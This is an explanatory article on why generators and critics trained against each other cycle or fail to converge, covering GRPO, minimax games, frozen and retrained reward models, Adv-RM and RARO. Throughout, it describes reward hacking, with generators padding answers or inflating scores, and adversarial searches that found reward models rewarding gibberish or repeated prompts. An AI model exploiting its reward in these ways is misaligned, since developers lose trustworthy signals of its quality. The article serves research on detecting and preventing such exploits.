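# Cycling and Non-Convergence When a Generator and a Critic Are Trained Against Each Other

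## How a generator and a critic train against each other

Adversarial training methods for language models improve two learned systems by having them compete. The generator, or policy, writes answers to prompts, and the critic scores them. These scores serve as the generator's reward. The critic keeps learning from the generator's current answers, whereas in the more common arrangement developers train the critic once and then keep it fixed. In self-play, a closely related method, the generator competes with copies of itself and a judge picks the better of two answers.

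Training a generator and a critic against each other can fail to settle. In some runs, the generator finds a pattern of answers that the critic scores too highly, the critic learns to score that pattern lower, the generator switches to another, and later the first pattern works again. This return of abandoned or countered strategies is called cycling, and it means that later models do not reliably beat earlier ones. In other runs, the critic ends up giving every answer the same verdict, which leaves the generator with no signal to learn from.

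### Preference learning and the two roles

These methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, fit a reward model to human preferences, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. The raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. To turn picks into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that

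P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))).

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and an output that scores 2 higher than another has about an 88% chance of being picked over it. The reward model is the function r that makes the recorded picks most likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the standard objective for the last step. The generator π should maximise its expected score minus a penalty, which is τ times the KL divergence between π and a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a generator that drifts far from its starting point may find exploits, which are patterns of answers that the critic scores highly although the answers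 are no better.

A frozen critic, one that never changes after its own training, leaves every exploit open for good. Retraining can close them. The generic RLHF algorithm in Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly alternates between two phases: update the reward model with fresh labels, then update the policy with the current reward model. The price is that the policy now learns in what they call a non-stationary environment, since the reward for the same answer changes from round to round. (Their algorithm also contains a "critic" in the older sense of reinforcement learning, a value function that predicts how much reward is still to come. That network is a bookkeeping device for the policy, and has no part in the contest between generator and judge.)

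### GRPO, and what happens when all rewards are equal

Several of the methods train the generator with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older algorithms train a value function next to the policy to supply a baseline, the reward one would have expected anyway. GRPO drops it. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of G answers, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes for each answer an advantage

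Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards within the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation 0.43, and the advantages come out at +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others.

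If all four earn the same reward, high or low, every numerator is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. *ExTra* (2026) states this as a lemma and adds that if training includes a KL penalty, the penalty is the only term left. So even when the critic gives every output the same reward, the penalty can still pull the generator back towards the reference policy.

This often happens even with a reliable judge. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in 28–45% of training batches for models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics with an automatic checker. The checker worked correctly, but the answers in each affected group were all right or all wrong. Across 245 configurations, how often the effect occurred early in training explained about 62% of the variance in final accuracy.

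The generator's training signal vanishes only when the critic gives every output in a group exactly the same score, such as 0.5. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which scales small differences up to full size. He and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a group sum to Gσ²/(σ + ε)². With ε = 0.0001 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, the sum is still 98% of its maximum. A little random noise in the critic's scores therefore gives the generator a nearly full-strength signal in a random direction.

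### The contest as a minimax problem

Let θ stand for the generator's parameters and φ for the critic's. In a plain version of the contest the critic should give high scores to a set of reference answers, say ones that experts wrote, and low scores to the generator's. With y* for a reference answer and y for a generated one, the problem is

min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ) = E[r(y*; φ)] − E[r(y; φ)].

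The critic's updates raise L, and the generator's updates lower it by making the generator's answers score better. The critic's scores must be bounded. Otherwise, the critic could raise L just by multiplying them all by ten. The game is zero-sum because each side's gain is the other's loss.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ*, φ*) from which neither side gains by changing alone:

L(θ*, φ) ≤ L(θ*, φ*) ≤ L(θ, φ*) for every θ and φ.

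In self-play under a preference judge, both players are policies, and an equilibrium policy is one that the judge prefers at least half the time against any other policy. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) warn in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the usual losses for neural networks are non-convex, so a pair of networks may have no equilibrium in which each uses a single parameter setting. Theorems about small games apply to language models only by analogy.

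The duality gap measures the distance from equilibrium in terms of payoff. It is

max over φ′ of L(θ, φ′) − min over θ′ of L(θ′, φ),

the total that the two players could gain if each switched to its best response. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. For large models nobody can compute it exactly, since the best response is itself the result of a training run.

Convergence can refer to the last iterate or the average iterate. The last iterate is the model at the end of the run. The average iterate is the mixture of all models along the way, which answers each prompt with a saved model picked at random. Averaging the networks' weights is a different procedure, which the theorems about mixtures do not cover.

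### The smallest example

Gidel and colleagues reach their toy case by making both networks linear and cutting the problem to one dimension. What is left is f(x, y) = xy. The generator controls x and lowers f, the critic controls y and raises it, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). Let both take a gradient step of size η at the same moment:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η yₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η xₜ

Square both lines and add them. The terms −2ηxₜyₜ and +2ηxₜyₜ cancel, which leaves

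xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²).

The squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, it grows 1% a step and reaches 2.70 times its initial value after 100 steps, while the distance itself grows to about 1.64 times its initial value. The pair also circles the equilibrium once every 63 steps. The distance grows even without noise or mistakes by either side, because each step is at right angles to the line joining the current position to the equilibrium, and a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. A smaller η slows the drift but never reverses it. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the procedure diverges at any positive learning rate. Gidel and colleagues prove that if the players take turns, so that the critic responds to the generator's new position, the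 pair stays at a bounded distance but still does not converge.

The average position is closer to equilibrium than the last iterate, because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel. Adding up the updates for y shows that the mean of x over t steps is (yₜ − y₀)/(ηt), and the updates for x give a mean of y equal to (x₀ − xₜ)/(ηt). The average's distance from equilibrium is therefore the net displacement since the start, divided by ηt. With simultaneous steps from (1, 0) and η = 0.1, the last iterate is 1.64 from equilibrium after 100 steps, and the average is 0.26 away. The average still diverges eventually, because the displacement grows exponentially while the divisor grows only in proportion to t. After 1,000 steps, the last iterate is 145 away and the average about 1.4. When the players take turns, the displacement stays bounded, so the average converges to equilibrium at a rate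 of 1/(ηt).

Something similar happens in games well beyond xy. No-regret algorithms are learning rules that, over a long run, do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In zero-sum games, their average play converges to a Nash equilibrium. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) recounts that the last iterate of multiplicative weights, the best-known of these algorithms, can fail to converge. Modified gradient steps that look ahead fix this for some games. The distinction matters in practice for anyone training a language model, because the guarantee applies to a mixture of all the checkpoints, which the developer would have to keep, and not to the final model alone.

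### Two causes of cycling

One cause of cycling is that the critic loses what it learned earlier. Suppose it scores long answers too highly. The generator learns to pad its answers, the critic trains on padded answers with low labels, and padding stops raising the score. The generator then shifts to another exploit, such as a confident tone with invented references. The critic now trains on short, confident answers, and nothing in the new data maintains the penalty on length. As the critic's weights shift to penalize the new exploit, the old penalty fades and padding raises the score again, even though the true ranking of the answers has not changed.

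How much the critic forgets depends on its training data. The generic algorithm of Kaufmann and colleagues adds labels to a growing dataset, so earlier exploits remain among the critic's examples. A critic trained only on the latest answers has no earlier examples to keep it from forgetting. The xy game is the extreme case because the critic is a single number, y, and retains only its current value.

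Researchers first met this problem on a large scale in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator turns random noise into images, a discriminator classifies images as real or fake, and the generator learns from those classifications. GANs produced realistic images but became known for unstable training. Goodfellow described the oscillation in 2016, and most of the fixes that others proposed were new objectives, such as the one used in the Wasserstein GAN of 2017. Gidel and colleagues instead attribute the oscillation to the update rule. They argue that it does not come from sampling noise and that plain gradient descent is unsuited to a two-player game. Averaging and look-ahead steps improved their results by 4–6% on two measures of image quality. This is evidence about the update rule, but it does not establish how much of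 the instability of real GANs comes from forgetting.

The other cause of cycling is circular preferences, which can occur even when the judge never changes. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, so a player who always switches to whatever beats the current choice cycles forever. Giving each option a single score cannot represent these preferences, because paper would have to score above rock, rock above scissors and scissors above paper. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer one number, so its preferences cannot form a loop, but the preferences of a judge that compares answers in pairs can.

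Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and remark that few games are purely one or the other. If g(v, w) is the margin by which agent v beats agent w, a game is transitive when g(v, w) is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and cyclic when each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Self-play works on the transitive part, but on the cyclic part it can run indefinitely without producing a stronger agent, because a version that beats the previous one may still lose to earlier ones.

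Their disc game shows this with continuous strategies. An agent is a point in a disc, and g(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Under self-play with gradient steps, an agent at (v₁, v₂) moves by η(v₂, −v₁). This is the xy update with the rotation reversed. The agent circles the centre, and its squared distance from the centre is multiplied by 1 + η² at each step until it reaches the rim. Each new agent beats its predecessor. With η = 0.1, it beats the last 31 versions but loses to the 32 before those.

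Two different failures, a critic that forgets and a loop in the preferences, can therefore share the same arithmetic, and the path of the parameters alone doesn't show which one is occurring. Their remedies differ. If the critic forgets, a replay buffer addresses the cause by storing earlier generator answers so that the critic can continue to train on them. If the preferences form a loop, even a perfect record of past answers doesn't change which answer beats which. The best available target is then a mixture, such as one third each of rock, paper and scissors, but training may not reach it or stay there.

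### Four ways a run can end

Convergence means the generator and critic approach an equilibrium and stay near it. Cycling means they return to earlier strategies. Convergence helps the user of a single model only if the last iterate converges.

Critic collapse is the state in which the critic gives every answer the same verdict. Under GRPO, the reward signal then vanishes, by the algebra above. The signal also vanishes when a working critic is far ahead of the generator, because the critic correctly rejects every generated answer and all answers in a group earn the same reward. Showing the critic some reference answers distinguishes the two cases. If it accepts those and rejects the generated ones, it still works, and the problem is the mismatch in strength.

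In the fourth outcome, the policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so the G samples for a prompt are nearly identical. They earn the same reward, so GRPO again has no reward differences to learn from, this time with a critic that still works. This outcome is easy to mistake for convergence because the policy stops changing. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock may stay fixed even though it loses every game to paper.

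### Why a wavy reward curve proves little

The reward in a training log is the current critic's score for the current generator, and both change during training. A fall in reward may mean that the generator got worse, or that the critic has just learned to recognise an exploit and now scores the same answers more accurately. A rise may be real improvement or a new exploit. A flat curve doesn't rule out cycling, because two equal copies of a model playing each other each win about half the time, however their strategy changes.

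Training can also oscillate without a trained adversary. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports repeated waves in the entropy of language models trained as agents, with no critic learning alongside them. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. The tasks included household chores in a text world (AlfWorld) and purchases in a simulated web shop (WebShop), and the training algorithms were GRPO and a variant of it, GIGPO.

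In the first phase, entropy falls as the model learns the format for calling tools. It then rises sharply. The proposed explanation is that correct and incorrect attempts have become very similar in the model's internal representations, so an update that suppresses a wrong attempt also lowers the probability of right ones, and the distribution flattens. The flatter policy samples more varied attempts, which weakens the interference, so correct attempts regain probability and entropy falls. As the policy narrows, its attempts become similar again and entropy spikes. Reward often stalled or dropped during the spikes, and in one WebShop run with a 1-billion-parameter model it fell to zero.

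An extra loss that pushes right and wrong attempts apart in representation space damped the waves and raised GRPO's success rate on that small model from 0% to almost 80%. This fits the proposed mechanism, though such a loss could also help for other reasons. If similar waves appeared in a run with a learning critic, the generator's own optimiser could have produced them without any contest between the two. Li and colleagues found that some faults, such as repeated sentences, persisted from one wave to the next. They did not test earlier models against later ones, so their waves are not evidence of cycling in the sense of returning strategies.

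### Playing saved models against each other

A stronger test saves copies of both sides during training and pairs copies from different points in the run. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) did this in *Skill Rating for Generative Models* with a GAN trained on photographs of house numbers. They saved 20 generators and 20 discriminators from a single run and played every pair, 400 matches in all. In each match the discriminator judged a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and each misjudged image counted as a win for the generator. Without the real images, a discriminator that had collapsed into calling everything fake could get a top rating.

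Later generators did better across the tournament, in step with an independent measure of image quality, so that run shows overall progress. With a forgetful critic, the grid should instead show a generator from early training fooling the early critics, failing against the middle ones, and fooling the late ones again. With a fixed judge, the equivalent check for a loop in its preferences is to play saved generators against each other and look for late ones that lose to early ones. The checks apply to the four outcomes roughly as follows.

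| Outcome | Reward curve | Check on saved models |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Levels off | Late generators hold their own against critics and rivals from any period |
| Cycling | May wave or stay flat | Early exploits work on late critics, or late generators lose to early ones |
| Critic collapse | Flat | The late critic gives reference answers, old answers and nonsense the same score |
| Concentration on one answer | Flat | The critic still separates good from bad, but samples for one prompt are near copies |

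Matches between distant checkpoints are needed to detect cycling. In the disc game at η = 0.1, a tournament restricted to models within 31 steps of each other would show only progress. Olsson and colleagues found that they could leave out distant matches and still recover the ranking by using a rating system like the one chess players use. That saves work in a run that is progressing. When one suspects cycling, one has to look at the grid of match results instead, because a single rating per player cannot represent a loop.

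The tournament scores models only against each other, so a generator that beats every saved critic may have found an exploit that none of them detects. Only an outside judge, such as a human rater, would notice. Olsson and colleagues scored one sample at a time and concede that a generator with little variety can do well under that format. Finding no cycle in the grid is also weaker evidence than finding one, because the models that would complete a cycle may be missing from the tournament. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of someone who has seen only rock and paper and concludes that paper is simply better.

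## Frozen reward models and reward models retrained in rounds

A frozen reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot cause cycling, because an exploit that scores well will always score well. Training keeps pushing the generator in the same direction, and developers update the critic to stop this exploitation. Several recent experiments measure how much the generator exploits a fixed critic and how much retraining the critic helps.

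### A frozen critic on an arithmetic puzzle

Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, trained a small flow language model (105 million parameters) on Game24, a puzzle in which the player must reach 24 from four given numbers, using each once. The model generates all the tokens of an answer together instead of one after another. It starts from random noise, refines it over 64 steps into embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens), and turns these into text only at the end. A program then checks the arithmetic and returns 1 or 0.

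The program's verdict doesn't show how to improve a half-refined answer, since a small change to the embeddings usually leaves the final text unchanged. So Han and colleagues trained a network to predict, from an unfinished answer, the chance that the finished one would pass. The generator then follows the gradient of that prediction. The network learned from the program's verdicts, not from human or model preferences. Strictly speaking, it is a value function rather than a judge of finished answers, but the generator's whole training signal came through it, so the generator could exploit its errors as other generators exploit a reward model's.

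Before the run, the predictor's values had a correlation of 0.93 with the true outcomes, and the attempt it ranked highest in a group was right 94% of the time, against 55% for a random pick. With the predictor frozen, training at first raised accuracy on unseen puzzles from 44.0% to 49.3%. Then the generator shifted to answers that the predictor had never been trained to score. Between update 250 and update 1,500, the predicted value on the training batch rose from about 3 logits to over 80, while the batch's true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Accuracy on unseen puzzles ended at 0.5%.

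A logit is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 3 corresponds to a predicted 95% chance of success, and a logit of 80 to a predicted chance of failure below one in 10³⁴. The generator was trained to maximize the logit itself, which has no upper limit, so it could always gain more reward by moving further in the wrong direction.

In an otherwise identical run, Han and colleagues refitted the last layers of the predictor after every generator update, and accuracy finished at 57.5%. Improving the frozen predictor with more training data before the run did not prevent the collapse, which began within a few hundred updates.

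Refitting the predictor's last layers throughout training was not enough either. Accuracy rose briefly at best, then fell to 4.1% when the predictor started from random weights and to 13.4% when it started from a copy of the generator that had not learned to predict outcomes. The layers beneath were fixed and didn't represent the difference between right and wrong answers, so refitting the last layers could do little to help.

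The refitted predictor trained on a replay buffer of 16,384 stored states. Each update added 32 new states, so the buffer covered the last 512 updates. (RARO, which trains a policy and a critic together on expert answers, also keeps a replay buffer.) The experiment therefore compares a frozen critic with one trained on both old and new answers. It doesn't test a critic trained only on the newest answers, which would be the most prone to forgetting. Han and colleagues also tracked accuracy and predicted value but not the kinds of wrong answer, so their curves don't show whether the generator ever returned to a kind of wrong answer it had stopped giving.

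Ordinary RLHF may not collapse as quickly. Following the critic's gradient is an unusually direct way to find its flaws, whereas GRPO uses only the scores of sampled answers. Han and colleagues say they did not test learned rewards.

### A critic simple enough to read

With a large reward model, one usually has to guess which feature the generator is exploiting. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) avoids this by using a tiny critic. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, in this case 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote, half for adults and half for children. The critic is a discriminator that estimates the probability D that an answer came from this set. The generator, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, trains with GRPO and a KL penalty, and its reward is log D.

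The discriminator's only inputs are eight numbers, not the text itself: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another model, five topic proportions, and the length in tokens divided by 2,048. It is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so anyone can tell from its coefficients what it rewards. In one run that began from a model already fine-tuned on the expert answers, the frozen discriminator had a coefficient on length of +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children. Other terms also involve length, but the discriminator generally rated longer answers as more expert.

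Under the frozen discriminator, the generator's mean answer length rose from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the expert answers averaged 532. When Wiliński and colleagues refitted the discriminator on recent answers throughout training, the mean rose only from 553 to 648.

They also measured the distance between the distributions of the model's and the experts' answer lengths, defined as the average change in answer length needed to turn one distribution into the other. The unit is again 2,048 tokens, so the frozen run's 0.463 for adults is about 950 tokens, and the refitted run's 0.085 is about 170. The table gives the adult figure first and the child figure second.

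| Starting model | Discriminator | Distance to expert lengths | Share of pairs in which the expert answer scores higher | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on expert answers | Frozen | 0.463 / 0.482 | 9% / 6% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned on expert answers | Refitted | 0.085 / 0.065 | 55% / 53% | 85.8% |
| Original | Frozen | 0.045 / 0.026 | 57% / 66% | 67.0% |
| Original | Refitted | 0.050 / 0.019 | 65% / 72% | 72.1% |

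In the first row, the discriminator scored the model's padded answers above the experts' answers more than 90% of the time, but its scores did not match the quality judgments of a separate language model. Before any reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model had won 79.0% of its comparisons with the original model, so training against the frozen discriminator made it worse. The model from the refitted run beat the one from the frozen run in 84.2% of their head-to-head comparisons, excluding ties.

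In the runs that began from the original model, by contrast, length did not drift under either schedule, and refitting won 53.4% of the head-to-head comparisons, which is too close to even to show which schedule is better. A plausible reason for the difference is that, in the other runs, fine-tuning had already brought the model's answers so close to the experts' that the first discriminator could hardly tell them apart (it scored the expert answer higher in 52% of pairs). A critic fitted to such small differences can easily rely on an incidental feature, which does no harm until a generator is trained against that critic.

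When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the advantage of refitting nearly vanished. Refitting scored 84.6% against 83.7% from the fine-tuned model, and 84.6% against 83.2% from the original. Refitting therefore helped here because it stopped the exploitation of length, and removing that feature worked about as well. They say their claim covers only the failure they observed and doesn't guarantee protection against other kinds of exploit. The quality figures also rest on a single judge model, and the error margins leave out variation between training runs. GAD, an adversarial distillation method, also includes a frozen-discriminator comparison.

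The best fit of a regularised logistic regression is unique, so each refit depends only on the data and not on the critic's previous weights. Half the weight in the data goes to the original examples, which are kept permanently. The other half goes to answers from the last 30 steps and their matched expert answers, with older ones counting for less. If the generator picked up a habit at step 100 and dropped it by step 200, that habit would be out of the data by step 230, and the critic could then overrate it again. Wiliński and colleagues tracked only one habit, length, which stayed down, and they saw no instability. They did not test later discriminators on the answers of earlier generators, which would be needed to detect other exploits returning.

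### Retraining in rounds

When the labels come from people, developers cannot refit the reward model after every generator update, because someone has to compare the new answers first. Instead, they retrain the reward model and the generator in alternating rounds. The data used to train each new reward model matters a great deal, as a crude calculation shows.

Suppose the only exploit is padding, and let dₖ be the amount by which the reward model of round k penalises padding too heavily. If dₖ is positive, the generator pads very little, the next batch of comparisons contains few padded answers, and a reward model trained on that batch alone learns too weak a penalty. Suppose the response is proportional, with strength s. Then

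dₖ₊₁ = −s dₖ if the reward model trains on the latest round only, and

dₖ₊₁ = −s (d₁ + … + dₖ)/k if it trains on all rounds together.

With s = 1.5 and d₁ = 1, training on the latest round gives errors of 1, −1.5, 2.25 and −3.38. Padding raises the reward in every second round, and the swings grow, though real swings would level off because real answers have a maximum length. Training on all rounds gives 1, −1.5, 0.38 and 0.06. With the latest round only, the errors shrink to zero if s is below 1. With all rounds, they eventually shrink to zero for any s, though a large s can make the first few rounds worse. The generator is the same in both cases, but the old comparisons keep the reward model from swinging all the way over.

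*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) connects retraining to performative prediction, a more general theory of models whose predictions change the data they later encounter. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the answers of a generator optimised against it produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to such a point when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the generator's answers. The last condition corresponds to a small s. Wolf and colleagues note that it generally fails in RLHF, because policy optimisation can turn a slight change in rewards into a very different policy. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence in RLHF, and whether retraining converges has to be tested by experiment.

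The experiment used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters, so that its "gold" scores could serve as the known truth about quality. The reward models in training had 70 million parameters and the generator had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, a new reward model was trained on those choices, and the generator was trained against it for 6,000 steps. Every reward model started from the same checkpoint rather than from the previous one's weights, so in the basic set-up only the data carried information from one reward model to the next.

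In the first round, gold scores collapsed in the familiar way. They fell below zero once the generator had moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, while the reward model's own scores stayed well above zero. By the fourth round, with the generator restarted each time from its original fine-tuned state, gold scores stayed positive even beyond that distance. Most of the improvement came early, with smaller gains after the third round. Some gap between the two scores remained after the fourth round under every design.

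Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to build the training set. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds did best, most visibly between 50 and 200 nats. That looks like support for the calculation above, but by round four the pooled set is also four times as large, and reward models with more data are harder to exploit anyway. A third variant separates the two effects. It drew a sample from all the rounds and kept the total as small as a single round's data. This did only slightly better than using the newest round alone, and it fell short of the full pool. So most of the benefit seems to come from the quantity of data, and rather little from remembering old answers as such. (The newest-only variant ran with four random seeds where the others had eight, which makes the small difference smaller still as evidence.)

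Another option is to keep the old reward models and combine them with the newest one by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights improved little on using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well by round four as pooling the data.

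The generator's starting point in each round also mattered. When each round continued from the previous generator, the generator exploited the reward model again in round two, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward models kept getting new data. Wolf and colleagues attributed this to falling entropy, meaning that after so much optimisation the generator's outputs varied too little for it to recover. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights improved the average result, but the worst seeds still did not recover. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable option, but it discarded whatever the generator had learned.

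Wolf and colleagues mention that iteration might produce a recurring cycle of overoptimisation in different forms. Their results cannot confirm or exclude this, because they recorded gold scores and reward-model scores, and a low gold score looks the same whether the generator has returned to an exploit from round one or found a new one. The fourth round generally beat the earlier ones, which is evidence against large swings in overall quality. But padding could still give way to flattery and return two rounds later, with less harm to quality each time.

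### Sending an adversary after the reward model

In ordinary retraining, the reward model learns about an exploit only after the generator has found it by chance. The idea of deliberately searching for exploits goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which proposed looking for answers on which a reward model and human annotators disagree. Nobody built such a search at the time, and it would have needed a lot of human labour.

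In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a verifier, a model that learns to judge solutions written by another model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that this method works only where a rule-based check exists, as it does for the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K collection. Even when a wrong solution to such a problem is persuasive, comparing its answer with the known one reveals the error, so the labels for retraining can be generated automatically. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice.

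Bukharin and colleagues' own method, Adv-RM, replaces the check with a second reward model. They train an adversary, itself a language model, to write answers that the target reward model R₁ scores highly and the other, R₂, scores very low. For a prompt x and an answer y, the adversary's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt, and C is chosen so that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the adversary gains far more from lowering R₂'s score than from raising R₁'s by the same amount. In a test with a simulated human rater, 93% of attacks met a strict standard of success, compared with 16% when the two reward models had equal weights and zero when the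 threshold was removed.

This approach treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of low quality, which is reliable only when the disagreement is extreme. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the adversary's answers. Bukharin and colleagues therefore keep only answers whose disagreement is far above the normal range. These answers need no human labels, because each one enters the training data as the loser of a pair, with a better-than-average ordinary answer as the winner.

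When three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters were attacked, human annotators judged the answer the model preferred to be the worse one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. The 27-billion-parameter model overrated answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks hardly transferred from one reward model to another. If exploits depend this much on the individual network, then training a new reward model may introduce weaknesses that its predecessor did not have, even while it fixes the old ones.

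For the retraining, Bukharin and colleagues used smaller reward models of 8 billion parameters. They added around 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, added the new adversarial pairs and trained again. After two rounds the attack stopped working. A generator could then train against the reward model for two to three times as many steps as usual before its quality fell, although in the simulated setting the best quality it reached was only slightly higher. Adding more adversarial data made the results worse, probably because the adversary's answers resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

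With two adversarial rounds, training takes about three times as much compute as standard RLHF. Standard RLHF takes 224 A100 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round trains an adversarial policy and another reward model, which adds another 224 GPU-hours, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

Of all these studies, Adv-RM comes closest to showing that old exploits stayed fixed. Its training data accumulate, so the exploits from the first round remain in the set as losing answers. Each new reward model is also searched for exploits again. That search could have found an old exploit that had started working again, but after two rounds it found nothing. The evidence is indirect, because Bukharin and colleagues do not report running the first round's attacks against the final reward model. They also acknowledge that the search misses any answer that both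 reward models wrongly score highly. The generator meant for actual use is trained only after these rounds, against a frozen reward model, so any exploit the adversary missed remains usable throughout that training.

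## RARO, where the critic was fooled in turn and then stopped judging

RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), unlike Adv-RM, keeps training its generator and critic against each other until the end. Cai and Provilkov (2025) designed it in *Escaping the Verifier* to teach language models to reason on tasks where no program can check an answer but expert answers are plentiful. Removing its replay buffer of the generator's earlier answers produced the clearest reported case of a two-stage failure: the critic's reward began to oscillate, and then the critic stopped choosing between answers.

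### From expert answers to a contest

RARO starts from questions that each have one expert answer but no record of the expert's reasoning. The natural goal is to maximize the probability of the expert answers. But when a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains to add up.

Cai and Provilkov get around this with inverse reinforcement learning. They look for a reward r such that the policy that is best under r makes the expert answers likely. With a KL penalty of strength β towards a reference policy π_ref, the best policy for a given reward is

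π*(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) · exp(r(a, q)/β) / Z(q),

where q is the question, a the answer, and Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating the log-likelihood of the expert answers under this policy gives the direction in which to change the reward's parameters φ:

∇L(φ) = (1/β) · (E[∇r(expert answer)] − E[∇r(policy answer)]).

The critic should raise the reward for expert answers and lower it for the policy's own answers. This is the basic minimax game again, this time derived from maximum likelihood.

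The derivation assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current reward whenever the reward changes. Under that assumption, training maximizes a single quantity, the likelihood of the expert answers, and cannot cycle if the steps are small enough. But finding the optimal policy for each reward takes a whole training run, so Cai and Provilkov use the current policy instead and update the policy and the reward one step at a time. This makes training a two-player game, and the guarantee against cycling no longer holds.

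### The critic and its rewards

In the first version of the method, the critic reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy". It receives a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The policy receives +1 when the critic labels its answer "expert" and −1 otherwise. This works badly once the policy gets close to the experts, because the critic's labels become random and the policy trains on noise.

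RARO's final critic is "relativistic", meaning that it reads the expert answer and a generated answer side by side. It reasons in writing and then returns one of three verdicts: answer 1, answer 2 or a tie. The rewards are

R_critic = 1 if it picks the expert answer, τ_crit if it declares a tie, and 0 if it picks the generated answer;

R_policy = 1 if the critic picks the generated answer, τ_pol if it declares a tie, and 0 if it picks the expert answer.

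On DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, Cai and Provilkov set τ_crit to 0.55 and τ_pol to 0.6. The policy needs τ_pol, its reward for a tie, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem can match the expert's but cannot be better. Without τ_pol, an accurate critic would never reward the policy.

One language model plays both roles under different prompts. In each training step it first writes answers to a batch of questions, in groups of 16 per question. It then judges each answer against the expert's, which sets the policy's rewards. For the critic's own training it judges a further set of pairs, half of them built from the current answers and half from a replay buffer that holds all earlier ones. A single GRPO update covers both roles by maximising

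λ_pol J_pol + λ_crit J_crit − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where J_pol and J_crit are the GRPO objectives for the two roles. On DeepMath, the weights are 1/9 for the policy and 8/9 for the critic, so judging counts eight times as much as answering.

### The run without the buffer

Cai and Provilkov removed one component at a time from RARO and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DeepMath. Before training, the model solved 29.6% of the 635 test problems. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, which RARO does not use, raised that to 50.9%.

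| Training method | Accuracy | Gap to full RARO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% | – |
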